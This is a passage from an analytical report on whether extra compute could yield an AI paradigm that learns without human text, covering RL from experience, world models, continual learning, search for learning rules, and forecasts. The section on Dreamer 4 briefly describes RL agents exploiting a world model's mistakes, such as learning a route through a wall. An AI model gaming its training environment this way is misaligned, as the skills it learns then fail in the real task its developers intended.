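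Silver and Sutton's evidence supports less than they propose. Their main example, AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it relied on the checker to judge its results, as a game-playing system relies on the game's rules. Their other example is DeepSeek's use of RL on a language model. In both cases, experience multiplied what the system got from human data, but neither example shows a general system working without that data.

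### Ineffable Intelligence's stricter version

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build AI without first training it on human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a system with "No pre-training. No imitation", which learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They are partners at Sequoia, which has invested in the company, and they are describing what it hopes to build.

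A simulated world would solve the problem of slow feedback, but it would have to contain whatever the system is meant to learn. A physics simulator could teach a system how to build bridges, but not how French contract law treats a late delivery. The environment could still include text, as a child's environment includes books. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and that experience includes people. A system that read text as part of its environment could still pass the deletion test if most of its abilities came from its own practice.

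*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed round. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment fund, also backs it. Three of the six researchers and executives who joined as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud service, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia is also helping to design Ineffable's infrastructure. It promotes RL as a way to "convert computation into new knowledge", and as the chip supplier it would gain if that proved true.

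Half of Ineffable's $1.1 billion would buy 275 million chip-hours at $2 an hour for an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 40 per cent of the estimated total for GPT-6 Astra. Ineffable can therefore afford either one run approaching the size of the largest or a long series of smaller experiments. The smaller experiments seem more useful now because nobody knows which environments would produce general ability. The best evidence for the approach is still AlphaZero, which is eight years old.

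### Predicting what matters in a video

A world model predicts what will happen next, usually given an action. A robot with a good world model can use it to test actions before moving. Video is the obvious training material because it shows objects falling, hands gripping and people walking without anyone having to describe them.

Yann LeCun argues that a model shouldn't try to predict every pixel. Nobody can predict where each leaf on a tree will be in the next frame, and a model that tries will use much of its capacity on that detail. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a list of abstract features instead. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta applied this to more than a million hours of internet video.

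Training hides parts of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into features, and another, the predictor, estimates the features of the hidden parts. The error is the distance between this estimate and the features that a second encoder computes from the whole clip. If the encoders gave every clip identical features, the error could fall to zero, but the features would be useless. To avoid that, Assran and colleagues made the second encoder slowly follow the first instead of letting the error adjust it directly.

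They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. This predictor also received the robot's movements, so it could learn their effects. For each task, the robot gets a picture of the goal. The program samples 800 movements, predicts the features that would follow each, and keeps the movements whose predicted features are closest to those of the picture. It samples again around those movements and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes the best movement before the program plans the next.

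The robots were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. With Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions, the rates were 15 and 10 per cent. Each figure covers only 20 trials. Assran and colleagues also gave the robot pictures of two intermediate stages, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

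They also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2 as about 15 times faster, but it also considered ten times as many movements, so it was about 150 times faster per movement. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place tasks in the one laboratory where both models ran.

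### A shortage of robot data

At the 30 tokens a second that Villalobos and colleagues chose, the million hours of video come to about 110 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of their estimate for the world's videos. General video is therefore abundant, but adding more of it helped only modestly. When Assran and colleagues increased the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one percentage point.

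Recordings that include a robot's actions are much scarcer. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) combined 23 public datasets from 12 types of robot to get 6,692 hours with actions, equivalent to one robot working non-stop for about nine months. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of a frozen encoder. The largest run used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Astra.

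Extra compute did bring new abilities, in a sensible order:

| Ability in simulation | Compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | about 10^20 |
| Moving while holding an object | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | about 10^21 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10^22 |

The last two also required a change of method. Models trained to predict only two steps ahead did not reliably get better at avoiding obstacles as they got larger. Training them to predict ten steps ahead fixed this.

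Zholus and colleagues found that the prediction error follows a curve of the form

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training compute, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. With the values for a real robot, the error falls from about 0.234 at 10^22 FLOP to 0.223 at 10^23, but cannot go below 0.218. The tenfold increase removes about 5 per cent of the error, and unlimited compute would remove only about 2 per cent more. The researchers conclude that their models are close to saturation with the current training method and data.

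Better methods can move that limit, since predicting further ahead also lowered E. But these models have come close to exhausting the value of compute far earlier than language models did. They have very little robot data, and more computing can't produce recordings of real robots.

On a real robot, given only a picture of the final goal, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67 per cent of trials at grasping an object, 50 per cent at lifting it and 27 per cent at pick-and-place, the most demanding task. A rival model, π0.5, which follows written instructions, succeeded in 5 per cent of trials at grasping, none at lifting and 53 per cent at pick-and-place. The models' goals and training differed too much for a direct comparison.

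Planning far ahead remains difficult because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes this family's results as promising but still limited. RoboJEPA also predicts only one future, even when a cup might tip either way. A version of JEPA that represents several possible futures has so far worked only in theory and toy experiments, according to *From Generation to Simulation*.

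### Practising inside generated video

Other researchers do generate the frames, because an agent can then practise inside the video. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent built at Google DeepMind to play the video game Minecraft. It first learns from recordings to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learns to predict what players did and which events earned a reward. Finally, it practises by RL inside its own predictions, without playing the real game.

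Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft this way, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It used a hundredth as much data as VPT, OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent. Getting a diamond at all is easier than getting one reliably, but it still requires a long series of steps to go right.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer obtained diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. It had to play the real game for 100 million steps, about 58 days at the game's usual speed, while experienced people take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. That version needed a simulator in which mistakes are harmless, whereas Dreamer 4 needed recordings of people who already knew how to play. Most real work has no such simulator, so systems would have to learn it from recordings.

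Once the world model is good enough, a developer can use compute to generate as much practice for the agent as they want, which is close to what the argument about surplus compute requires. But the agent can't learn facts from practice if the world model has them wrong, and RL tends to find and exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly lets a player walk through a wall, the agent may learn a route that depends on doing so.

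Training may require little action data. Dreamer 4 learned most of its knowledge from video without recorded actions, and Hafner and colleagues hope to extend this to ordinary web video. Genie 3, another DeepMind model, already generates varied scenes that a user can move through. According to Hafner and colleagues, such models still have difficulty simulating the exact physics of objects, and often need many chips to run a single scene in real time. A chess program needs almost no computing to work out the next position, so generating experience in these worlds takes far more computing than it did for AlphaZero.

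LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to TMTPost. Meta and Google DeepMind also fund work on world models, from much larger budgets. Together, AMI Labs and Ineffable raised about as much as Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in three weeks.

### Models that keep learning after release

A released language model can learn from its prompt, but it normally starts the next conversation with the same parameters. Continual learning would let a model keep what it learns on the job, which could help with work that nobody has written down.

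The usual difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes parameters that old skills also depend on, so a model trained for a month on one company's accounts may get worse at chemistry. A developer can mix in old examples, but much of the compute is then used to relearn old material.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. But the best-known results for that algorithm, which Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, are about a different problem, in which networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose their ability to learn new ones. The algorithm prevents this by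 resetting a few little-used units at a time, which doesn't by itself preserve what the network has already learned.

Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, Ineffable's plan for a simulated world built to teach has a serious problem, because a learner would get plenty of practice at the wrong things. Sutton makes this argument even though he and Silver wrote their proposal together.

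Test-time training is a more modest version that already works on language models. The model trains briefly on the material it is given, before or while answering. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested this on difficult reasoning tasks with ten examples each. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.5 per cent with the examples only in its prompt, and 57.8 per cent when it also trained on them.

For long documents, the main advantage is speed. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so each token takes more computation than the last. Tandon and colleagues (2025) had a model with 3 billion parameters compress a document into some of its parameters while processing it. Its loss improved with longer documents as much as an ordinary transformer's did, and it processed text 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But the ordinary transformer was far better at finding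 a specific detail in a long text, because it still had access to the exact words.

Google's Nested Learning (2025) divides a model into parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts change with nearly every passage and hold recent details, while slow parts change rarely and keep lasting knowledge. A test model called Hope, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, predicted text better than a transformer of the same size and did well at retrieving details from long passages. But Hope is far smaller than the leading models, and the tests were short. None showed a model improving at a job for a year without forgetting anything important.

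Continual learning could use a lot of compute, because training on a token takes about three times as much compute as reading it. Storage would also be a problem if each customer's model learned separately, because a million copies of a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 million terabytes. Developers would more likely keep one shared model and store a small set of changes for each customer. They would also have to keep checking the model, because its behaviour could change after its safety tests.

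Much of this research happens inside large companies such as Google, which don't publish separate budgets for it. These companies have a strong reason to add continual learning to the models they already sell rather than start again.

### Searching for the learning method itself

If what's missing is a good idea for a learning method, more computing might help find one. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, proposed in 2019 that researchers build "AI-generating algorithms" to search for network designs, learning rules, and environments that teach useful skills. Progress on all three together might produce general intelligence, much as evolution did.

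Evolution also shows how much computing this could take. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Cotra estimated that repeating the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history would take about 10^41 FLOP. That is 10^14 times the estimate for Astra, an increase that would take 23 years at fourfold growth a year, if such growth could last. Researchers can search far more efficiently than evolution did, but nobody knows by how much.

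The best result so far is a learning rule for RL that Oh, Silver and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a population of agents on video games. A separate neural network, rather than a formula written by people, determined how each agent changed after playing. The researchers adjusted that network so that agents using it earned higher scores after learning. The resulting rule beat every existing rule on the standard set of 57 Atari games. It also beat several leading methods on games that weren't used to develop it. Developing the rule on a larger and more varied set of games improved it.

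This is evidence that compute can replace some human invention. But the search needs many complete or partial training runs to judge a single rule. Game scores come quickly and take little compute, whereas a rule for learning medicine would need an equally quick test of medical skill. Junhyuk Oh, who led the work, now runs RL at Ineffable, according to Kahn, so the company can try the approach on its own learners.

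Evolution strategies offer a simpler kind of search. The program makes many copies of a model, adds different random changes to each copy's parameters, and scores them all. It then updates the original:

θ ← θ + η / (nσ) × Σ F ε

θ is the list of parameters, n is the number of copies, ε is the random change to a copy, σ is the size of the changes, F is the copy's score, and η sets how far to move. Changes that scored well pull the model towards them. The method needs no backpropagation, and computers working on separate copies have to exchange very little information, so it suits large numbers of chips.

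Its weakness is that random changes give a poor estimate of the best update when a model has many parameters. With a billion parameters and a million copies, the cosine between the update and the best direction is about 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sarkar and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the computation each copy needs by restricting the form of the random changes. For models with billions of parameters, they reported training up to a hundred times faster than with the plain method.

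Qiu and colleagues (2025) improved already trained language models using populations of only about 30 randomly changed copies, which is surprisingly few. This probably works because pretraining has already left the model close to many good solutions, so a random change has a fair chance of helping. If so, the method's success depends on the human text used in pretraining, which it might seem to replace.

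People can also use language models to propose and test new methods, but that search starts from a system trained on text. Funding for this family of approaches is hard to separate from funding for other research. Google DeepMind funded the work on learning rules, and much of the other work comes from universities and smaller laboratories.

### Which would count as a new paradigm?

| Approach | Need for human text | Need for compute | Best evidence | Distance from leading language models |
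|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience without human examples | None in principle | Very high, since compute produces the data | AlphaZero's play in three board games | Very large, with no general system yet |
| World models | Little, but much video and robot data | Modest so far, with data the tighter limit | Robots moving objects in new laboratories, and Minecraft diamonds | Large outside physical tasks and games |
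| Learning after release | High, for the starting model | About three times that of reading alone | Loss equal to a transformer's on long documents, at higher speed | Small, as an addition to existing models |
| Search for a learning method | None for games, high for language | High, since each test trains a learner | A rule that beat human designs on Atari | Large, though a good rule could spread quickly |

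A successful version of Ineffable's plan would pass the deletion test by design. It would also have to match the best language models, and board games are no guide to how long that would take.

World models could also qualify if most of a system's abilities came from video and practice. But video alone is a poor way to learn law or algebra, and developers are already combining world models with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes one robot system that adds JEPA's predictions to a pretrained vision-language model, and another whose predictor starts from Qwen, Alibaba's language model. Without the text stage of training, such a system could still predict that a cup will fall, but it could not understand an instruction to catch it.

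Continual learning and test-time training will most likely become features of language models. They may relieve a shortage of data by letting models learn from their own work, but the tests so far all start from a model that has learned from human text. A learning rule found by search could improve language models by helping them learn more from each page. Used in a simulated world, the same rule might instead provide what a learner like Silver's lacks.

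Absorbing a new component into an existing product is also easier commercially than replacing the product. The component only has to improve the product slightly to be worth adding, while a replacement has to match everything the product already does. Ineffable and AMI Labs can pursue a replacement because each has about a billion dollars and investors who have agreed to wait.

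## Does more computing lead to new paradigms?

The argument about surplus compute assumes that more computing makes a new paradigm more likely, which could happen in two ways. Researchers may already know a method that would work with more computing, in which case progress should follow the growth of compute fairly directly. Or the method may still be unknown, and more computing would let researchers run the experiments that find it. This second route works only if they use the compute to test unfamiliar ideas and can recognise a good result.

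### What arrived last?

The best evidence that more computing leads to new paradigms is the success of deep neural networks in 2012. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Researchers had deep convolutional networks, which suit images, by 1982 and trained them with backpropagation in 1989. But most of the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising.

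Hooker mainly blames the hardware. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which involves a huge number of simple, independent calculations. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and passed the data through a single channel to memory, so they were too slow for deep networks. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for games and animation, could do many of these calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

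AlexNet, which won over much of the field in 2012, was trained on just two GPUs. But it also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released only in 2009. Fast chips and a large dataset arrived at about the same time, some two decades after the main idea behind the network.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, had a different history. Earlier language models were often LSTMs, a 1990s design that processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. Training an LSTM is slow because the computer can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. Attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens directly, was about three years old, and researchers were adding it to LSTMs and similar networks. The transformer dropped the step-by-step processing and relied on attention, so training could process a whole passage at once.

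In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, Sutskever says that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he compares to about two of today's. GPUs had been common in AI laboratories for years before that paper. The last thing needed was an insight, although part of it was how to make full use of GPUs.

Reasoning models came out in 2024, though reinforcement learning was decades old and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps. The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models took little compute but needed a strong base model. GPT-4 had been available for 18 months when OpenAI released o1, so a working training method was probably the last requirement to be met.

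| Change | Age of the main idea | What arrived last |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images, 2012 | At least 23 years | Fast parallel chips and a large labelled dataset |
| Transformer, 2017 | About 3 years, for attention | The insight that attention could replace step-by-step reading |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Decades for RL, about 2 years for written-out steps | A working recipe, once base models were good enough |

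AlexNet, in 2012, is the only clear case of more compute making an old idea work. The transformer and reasoning models also don't meet this report's definition of a paradigm shift, and even AlexNet learned from labels that people supplied.

These examples are also all successes. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which apply hand-written rules to a store of facts. They had programming languages that suited this work, and several of the special-purpose computers of the 1980s did too. Computers have become far faster since then, but symbolic systems have not regained their lead.

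### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computing eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. He says researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge the obvious way to improve a system. This helps at first and is satisfying to do, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computing becomes available for the general methods to use.

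Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He concludes that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem able to keep improving with more compute.

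It isn't obvious what this implies for language models. They are general learners that improve with compute, and nobody writes grammar rules into them. But Sutton wants systems that can "discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered, and a model trained on the web contains a great deal of that. Language models are another example of the lesson if human text is just data, but if it counts as built-in human knowledge, the lesson predicts that they will level off and be overtaken by something that learns for itself.

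The lesson is also little help in predicting when a method will succeed. Go followed the same pattern as chess, but 20 years later. Sutton notes that learning from self-play was important in Go, while learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. So two decades of faster machines were not enough without a better way to judge positions. Someone who applied the bitter lesson to Go in 1997 would have correctly predicted the kind of method that would win, but could have misjudged the date by 15 years.

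### Chips that favour one method

More compute helps a method only if the method runs well on the available chips. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep networks were at a disadvantage for decades, until hardware that suited them became available. AI chips now specialise in the matrix multiplication that deep networks need, which could put other ideas at the same disadvantage.

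Her example is capsule networks, which researchers designed to fix weaknesses in ordinary image networks, such as their poor grasp of rotated objects. In 2019 Barham and Isard reported that capsule networks were hard to train on specialised chips because their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, but the hardware made them harder to test.

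In 2020 Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, over two to three years. A chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, so chip designers concentrate on methods that already have customers.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips made for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. That seems a weak example, because diffusion language models are usually transformers themselves and run well on the same chips. The continual learners that Sutton and Javed want to build are a better one. A GPU works efficiently when it processes a large batch of data each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. A system that adjusts itself after every observation would leave most of the chip idle. A surplus of a million H100s would therefore help such a learner much less than it would help a language model. World models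 and agents that practise in simulation are less disadvantaged, since they mostly use the same kinds of network as language models.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. But chip makers would still need years to respond, and would want some evidence that the method works. A method that runs well on GPUs therefore has a large advantage if it has to arrive before a text shortage, which may come in 2029 or 2030.

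### Some inventions pay off only at scale

Studies of algorithmic progress try to separate the contribution of ideas from that of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

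The constant k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k from families of Llama models, which Meta built with the same recipe at different sizes, averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year, and it depends heavily on which Llama family is used to find k. But taken at face value, it implies that the sixfold progress in methods and data contributes more than the fourfold growth in compute, which seems to favour the view that ideas matter most.

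*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that algorithmic progress can be separated from growth in computing. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main inventions and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the inventions they had not tested contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. That left a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

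Most of the efficiency gain seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In small training runs, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves raises the ratio to 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure used for 2023, even an early version of the transformer comes out 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

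Developers also changed how they divided compute between model size and text. In 2020 the standard advice was to put most extra compute into larger models, whereas the Chinchilla recipe increases model size and text in equal proportion. This change improved efficiency another 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. All the smaller inventions together gave a further 2.6-fold gain, bringing the total to about 3,400-fold. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research may have improved efficiency 20-fold.

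An annual rate of algorithmic progress is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers have new ideas. If an invention becomes more valuable with scale, a company that only buys more chips will appear to make algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues show this with sparse transformers, which they assume are always twice as efficient as dense ones. The efficiency of ever larger sparse transformers grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant when measured against a dense transformer.

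*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold figure, estimates that the transformer improved models as much as about seven times more compute would have, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. It adds that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively, and Gundlach and colleagues found roughly that effect.

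Their results support both parts of the causal claim. More compute made a known method much more valuable. More compute may also be necessary for finding new methods, because an invention that helps only at scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and a researcher without many chips may drop it. But the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. They also tuned their LSTMs less thoroughly than the field has tuned transformers, which could exaggerate the difference.

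### Is compute or insight the scarce input?

Sutskever reads the same history differently. He argues that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but could run only small demonstrations that convinced nobody. Now, he says, "there are more companies than ideas", and researchers can test most ideas without the world's largest cluster.

He thinks the success of scaling caused part of this shortage. Adding compute and data to a known recipe is a less risky investment than paying researchers to look for something new, so most companies did the same thing. If that's right, abundant compute can delay a new paradigm by making the existing one a safe place to spend money.

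The calculations support him on how much compute experiments need. The larger of the original transformer models took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra would be enough for around 50,000 training runs of that size. Any leading company could have done that many runs years ago, so a lack of chips has not held back any method that researchers can recognise in a run of that size.

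Dwarkesh Patel objected that the transformer became famous only as people confirmed its value at larger and larger scale, and that a company with 50 ideas might not be able to tell which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but said that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to prove its approach. The company had raised $3 billion, while OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever's response to this gap was that his rivals spread their research over many more projects.

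Sutskever has a stake in this view because his company can't outspend OpenAI. He also declined to describe his ideas for making models learn more like people do, so outsiders can't judge how much compute those ideas need.

The transformer fits his account fairly well. It beat the LSTM about eightfold even in tiny experiments, so a small laboratory could have spotted it. The harder case is a method that does worse than a transformer below 10^22 FLOP and better above it. It would fail every test below that scale, and probably nobody would fund a larger one. We can't tell how many such methods exist, because researchers would have abandoned them.

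Sutskever later clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 fits the first claim. The second is harder to test without knowing what he thinks is missing.

### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute carries a 10 per cent chance of a new paradigm. If compute grows g-fold a year, it goes through log10(g) tenfold increases a year, and the annual chance is

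1 − 0.9^(log10 g)

Fourfold annual growth in computing is about 0.6 of an order of magnitude, which gives a 6.1 per cent chance of a new paradigm each year. If growth slows to 1.4-fold, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent. Over five years, the chance is 27 per cent at the faster rate and 7 per cent at the slower one.

The model can also estimate the chance that a new paradigm arrives before text runs short. In the simplest of the earlier forecasts, dense models use the whole stock of text once training runs reach 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 27 times the estimate for Astra, or 270 times a run of 10^26 FLOP.

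| Chance per tenfold increase | Per year, fourfold growth | Per year, 1.4-fold growth | Before the shortage, from 10^27 FLOP | Before the shortage, from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 7% | 12% |
| 10% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 14% | 23% |
| 30% | 19% | 5.1% | 40% | 58% |

The growth rate has no effect on the last two columns. In this model, compute drives both the search for a new paradigm and the need for text, so slower growth delays the new paradigm and the text shortage equally. Faster growth brings a new paradigm sooner, but doesn't make it more likely to arrive before the shortage. Methods that save text improve those odds, because they let compute grow further before the text runs out.

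The 10 per cent chance of a new paradigm with each tenfold increase in compute is an assumption, and history provides little evidence for or against it. From AlexNet, at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, to GPT-4, the compute used in leading training runs grew about 40-millionfold, or 7.6 tenfold increases. If the transformer and reasoning models both count as new paradigms, the chance per tenfold increase was about one in four. Under the stricter definition used here, neither counts, so the period had no new paradigms. If the chance were 10 per cent each time, there would be a 45 per cent chance of that result.

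The model also makes a more basic mistake, which is to put the chance of a new paradigm at zero if compute stops growing. Researchers could still have ideas and test them on existing chips. Someone who agrees with Sutskever would add a fixed yearly chance of a new paradigm that doesn't depend on compute. The growth rate would then matter to the race after all, and slower growth would make a new paradigm more likely to come first, because researchers would have more years to think before the text ran out.

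The annual chance also depends on which compute is growing. OpenAI's research compute only about doubled from 2024 to 2025, and at that rate the chance is 3 per cent rather than 6. Much of this compute goes to improving language models, which may contribute little to the search for an alternative. Even after its discovery, a new method would need time to overtake language models. More than five years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT, and the transformer faced much weaker competition than a new method would now. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for the title question, unless the true chance per tenfold increase is well above the one assumed.

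Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is a much more elaborate model that also treats compute as the main driver. It estimates the compute needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. The anchors are estimates based on biology, from about 10^24 FLOP for the computation in one human childhood to 10^41 for all of evolution. Cotra weighted each anchor and then projected when developers could afford that much compute, allowing for cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which she later brought forward.

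Spreading the probability evenly between those two anchors would give about 6 per cent for each of the 17 tenfold increases, not far from the 10 per cent assumed above. Cotra's weights were uneven, however, and her question was different, because a language model could be transformative without a new paradigm. She mostly assumes that researchers will have worked out the method by the time they can afford the training.

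The lowest anchor, the compute figure for a human childhood, gives reason to be cautious about that assumption. Astra's estimated compute is about a thousand times that figure, yet developers still don't have a human-like learner.

### What people predict

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent were from companies. The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, they pointed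 to weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning and memory.

The respondents answered before the mathematical results and the renewed fall in pretraining loss of 2026, so they might answer differently now. They also weren't asked what would supply the missing piece, so "very unlikely" could have come from someone who expects surplus compute to produce a new paradigm or from someone who expects to wait decades for an insight.

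Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more optimistic about finding new methods. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes him as betting that a new architecture will be found that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a gain of that size could be a factor of hundreds at large scale. But a new architecture alone would not count as a new paradigm in this report.

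Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public wager on almost this question. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. A play-money prediction market on the wager, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, gave him a 64 per cent chance in April 2026, up from 56 per cent in August 2025. A similar question that the forecasting site Metaculus opened in 2024 stood at 90 per cent in February 2025 and 98 per cent that November, when it had only 19 forecasters.

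With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks likely to win because the strong models with published designs still rely on attention. Most of the doubt is about what counts as "Transformer-like". One Manifold user reported that Rush accepts mixtures of experts if the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combine attention with layers that carry a summary of earlier text forward, much like an LSTM. Uncertainty about whether hybrids count may explain some of the gap between the two forecasts.

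A Manifold user who had bet against the transformer gave up the position because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on RL instead. This resembles Sutskever's complaint about scaling, with RL as the new safe investment. But the bet's outcome wouldn't show whether a paradigm shift is near, because the bet is about the network's design rather than what the network learns from. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4, for example, both use transformers to learn from video.

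## Could AI systems find the next paradigm themselves?

Companies could also use surplus compute to run language models as AI researchers. If those models discovered a method that learns well from little data, their developer could switch to it. The present paradigm would only have to last until language models could make that discovery. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says the leading companies plan to handle jobs that can't be trained for in advance by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the data problem. The essay leaves open whether systems that need so much data can discover such a method.

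### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks that AI systems can find the next paradigm themselves. He expects developers to scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. By this he means that a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only human researchers who had no AI developed after 2020. Because people and AI have different strengths, he thinks that together they might then make ten times as much progress as people alone. In his account, this leads to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster inside a data centre.

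Davidson doesn't think this explosion requires more data. Researchers can run many experiments on the same text, and one of their aims is to get the same results from less of it.

Davidson argues that people who worry that a method developed on programming and mathematics might fail at medicine or plumbing are confusing trained models with learning algorithms. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both. The transformer was designed to process text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human learning algorithm for hunting on the savanna, and people now also use it to learn string theory.

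These examples show that one algorithm can work in several fields, but his argument also requires it to need little data in all of them. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, and transformers usually need a lot of data in each new field. The human brain is the only example of learning from little data across fields, and nobody knows its algorithm.

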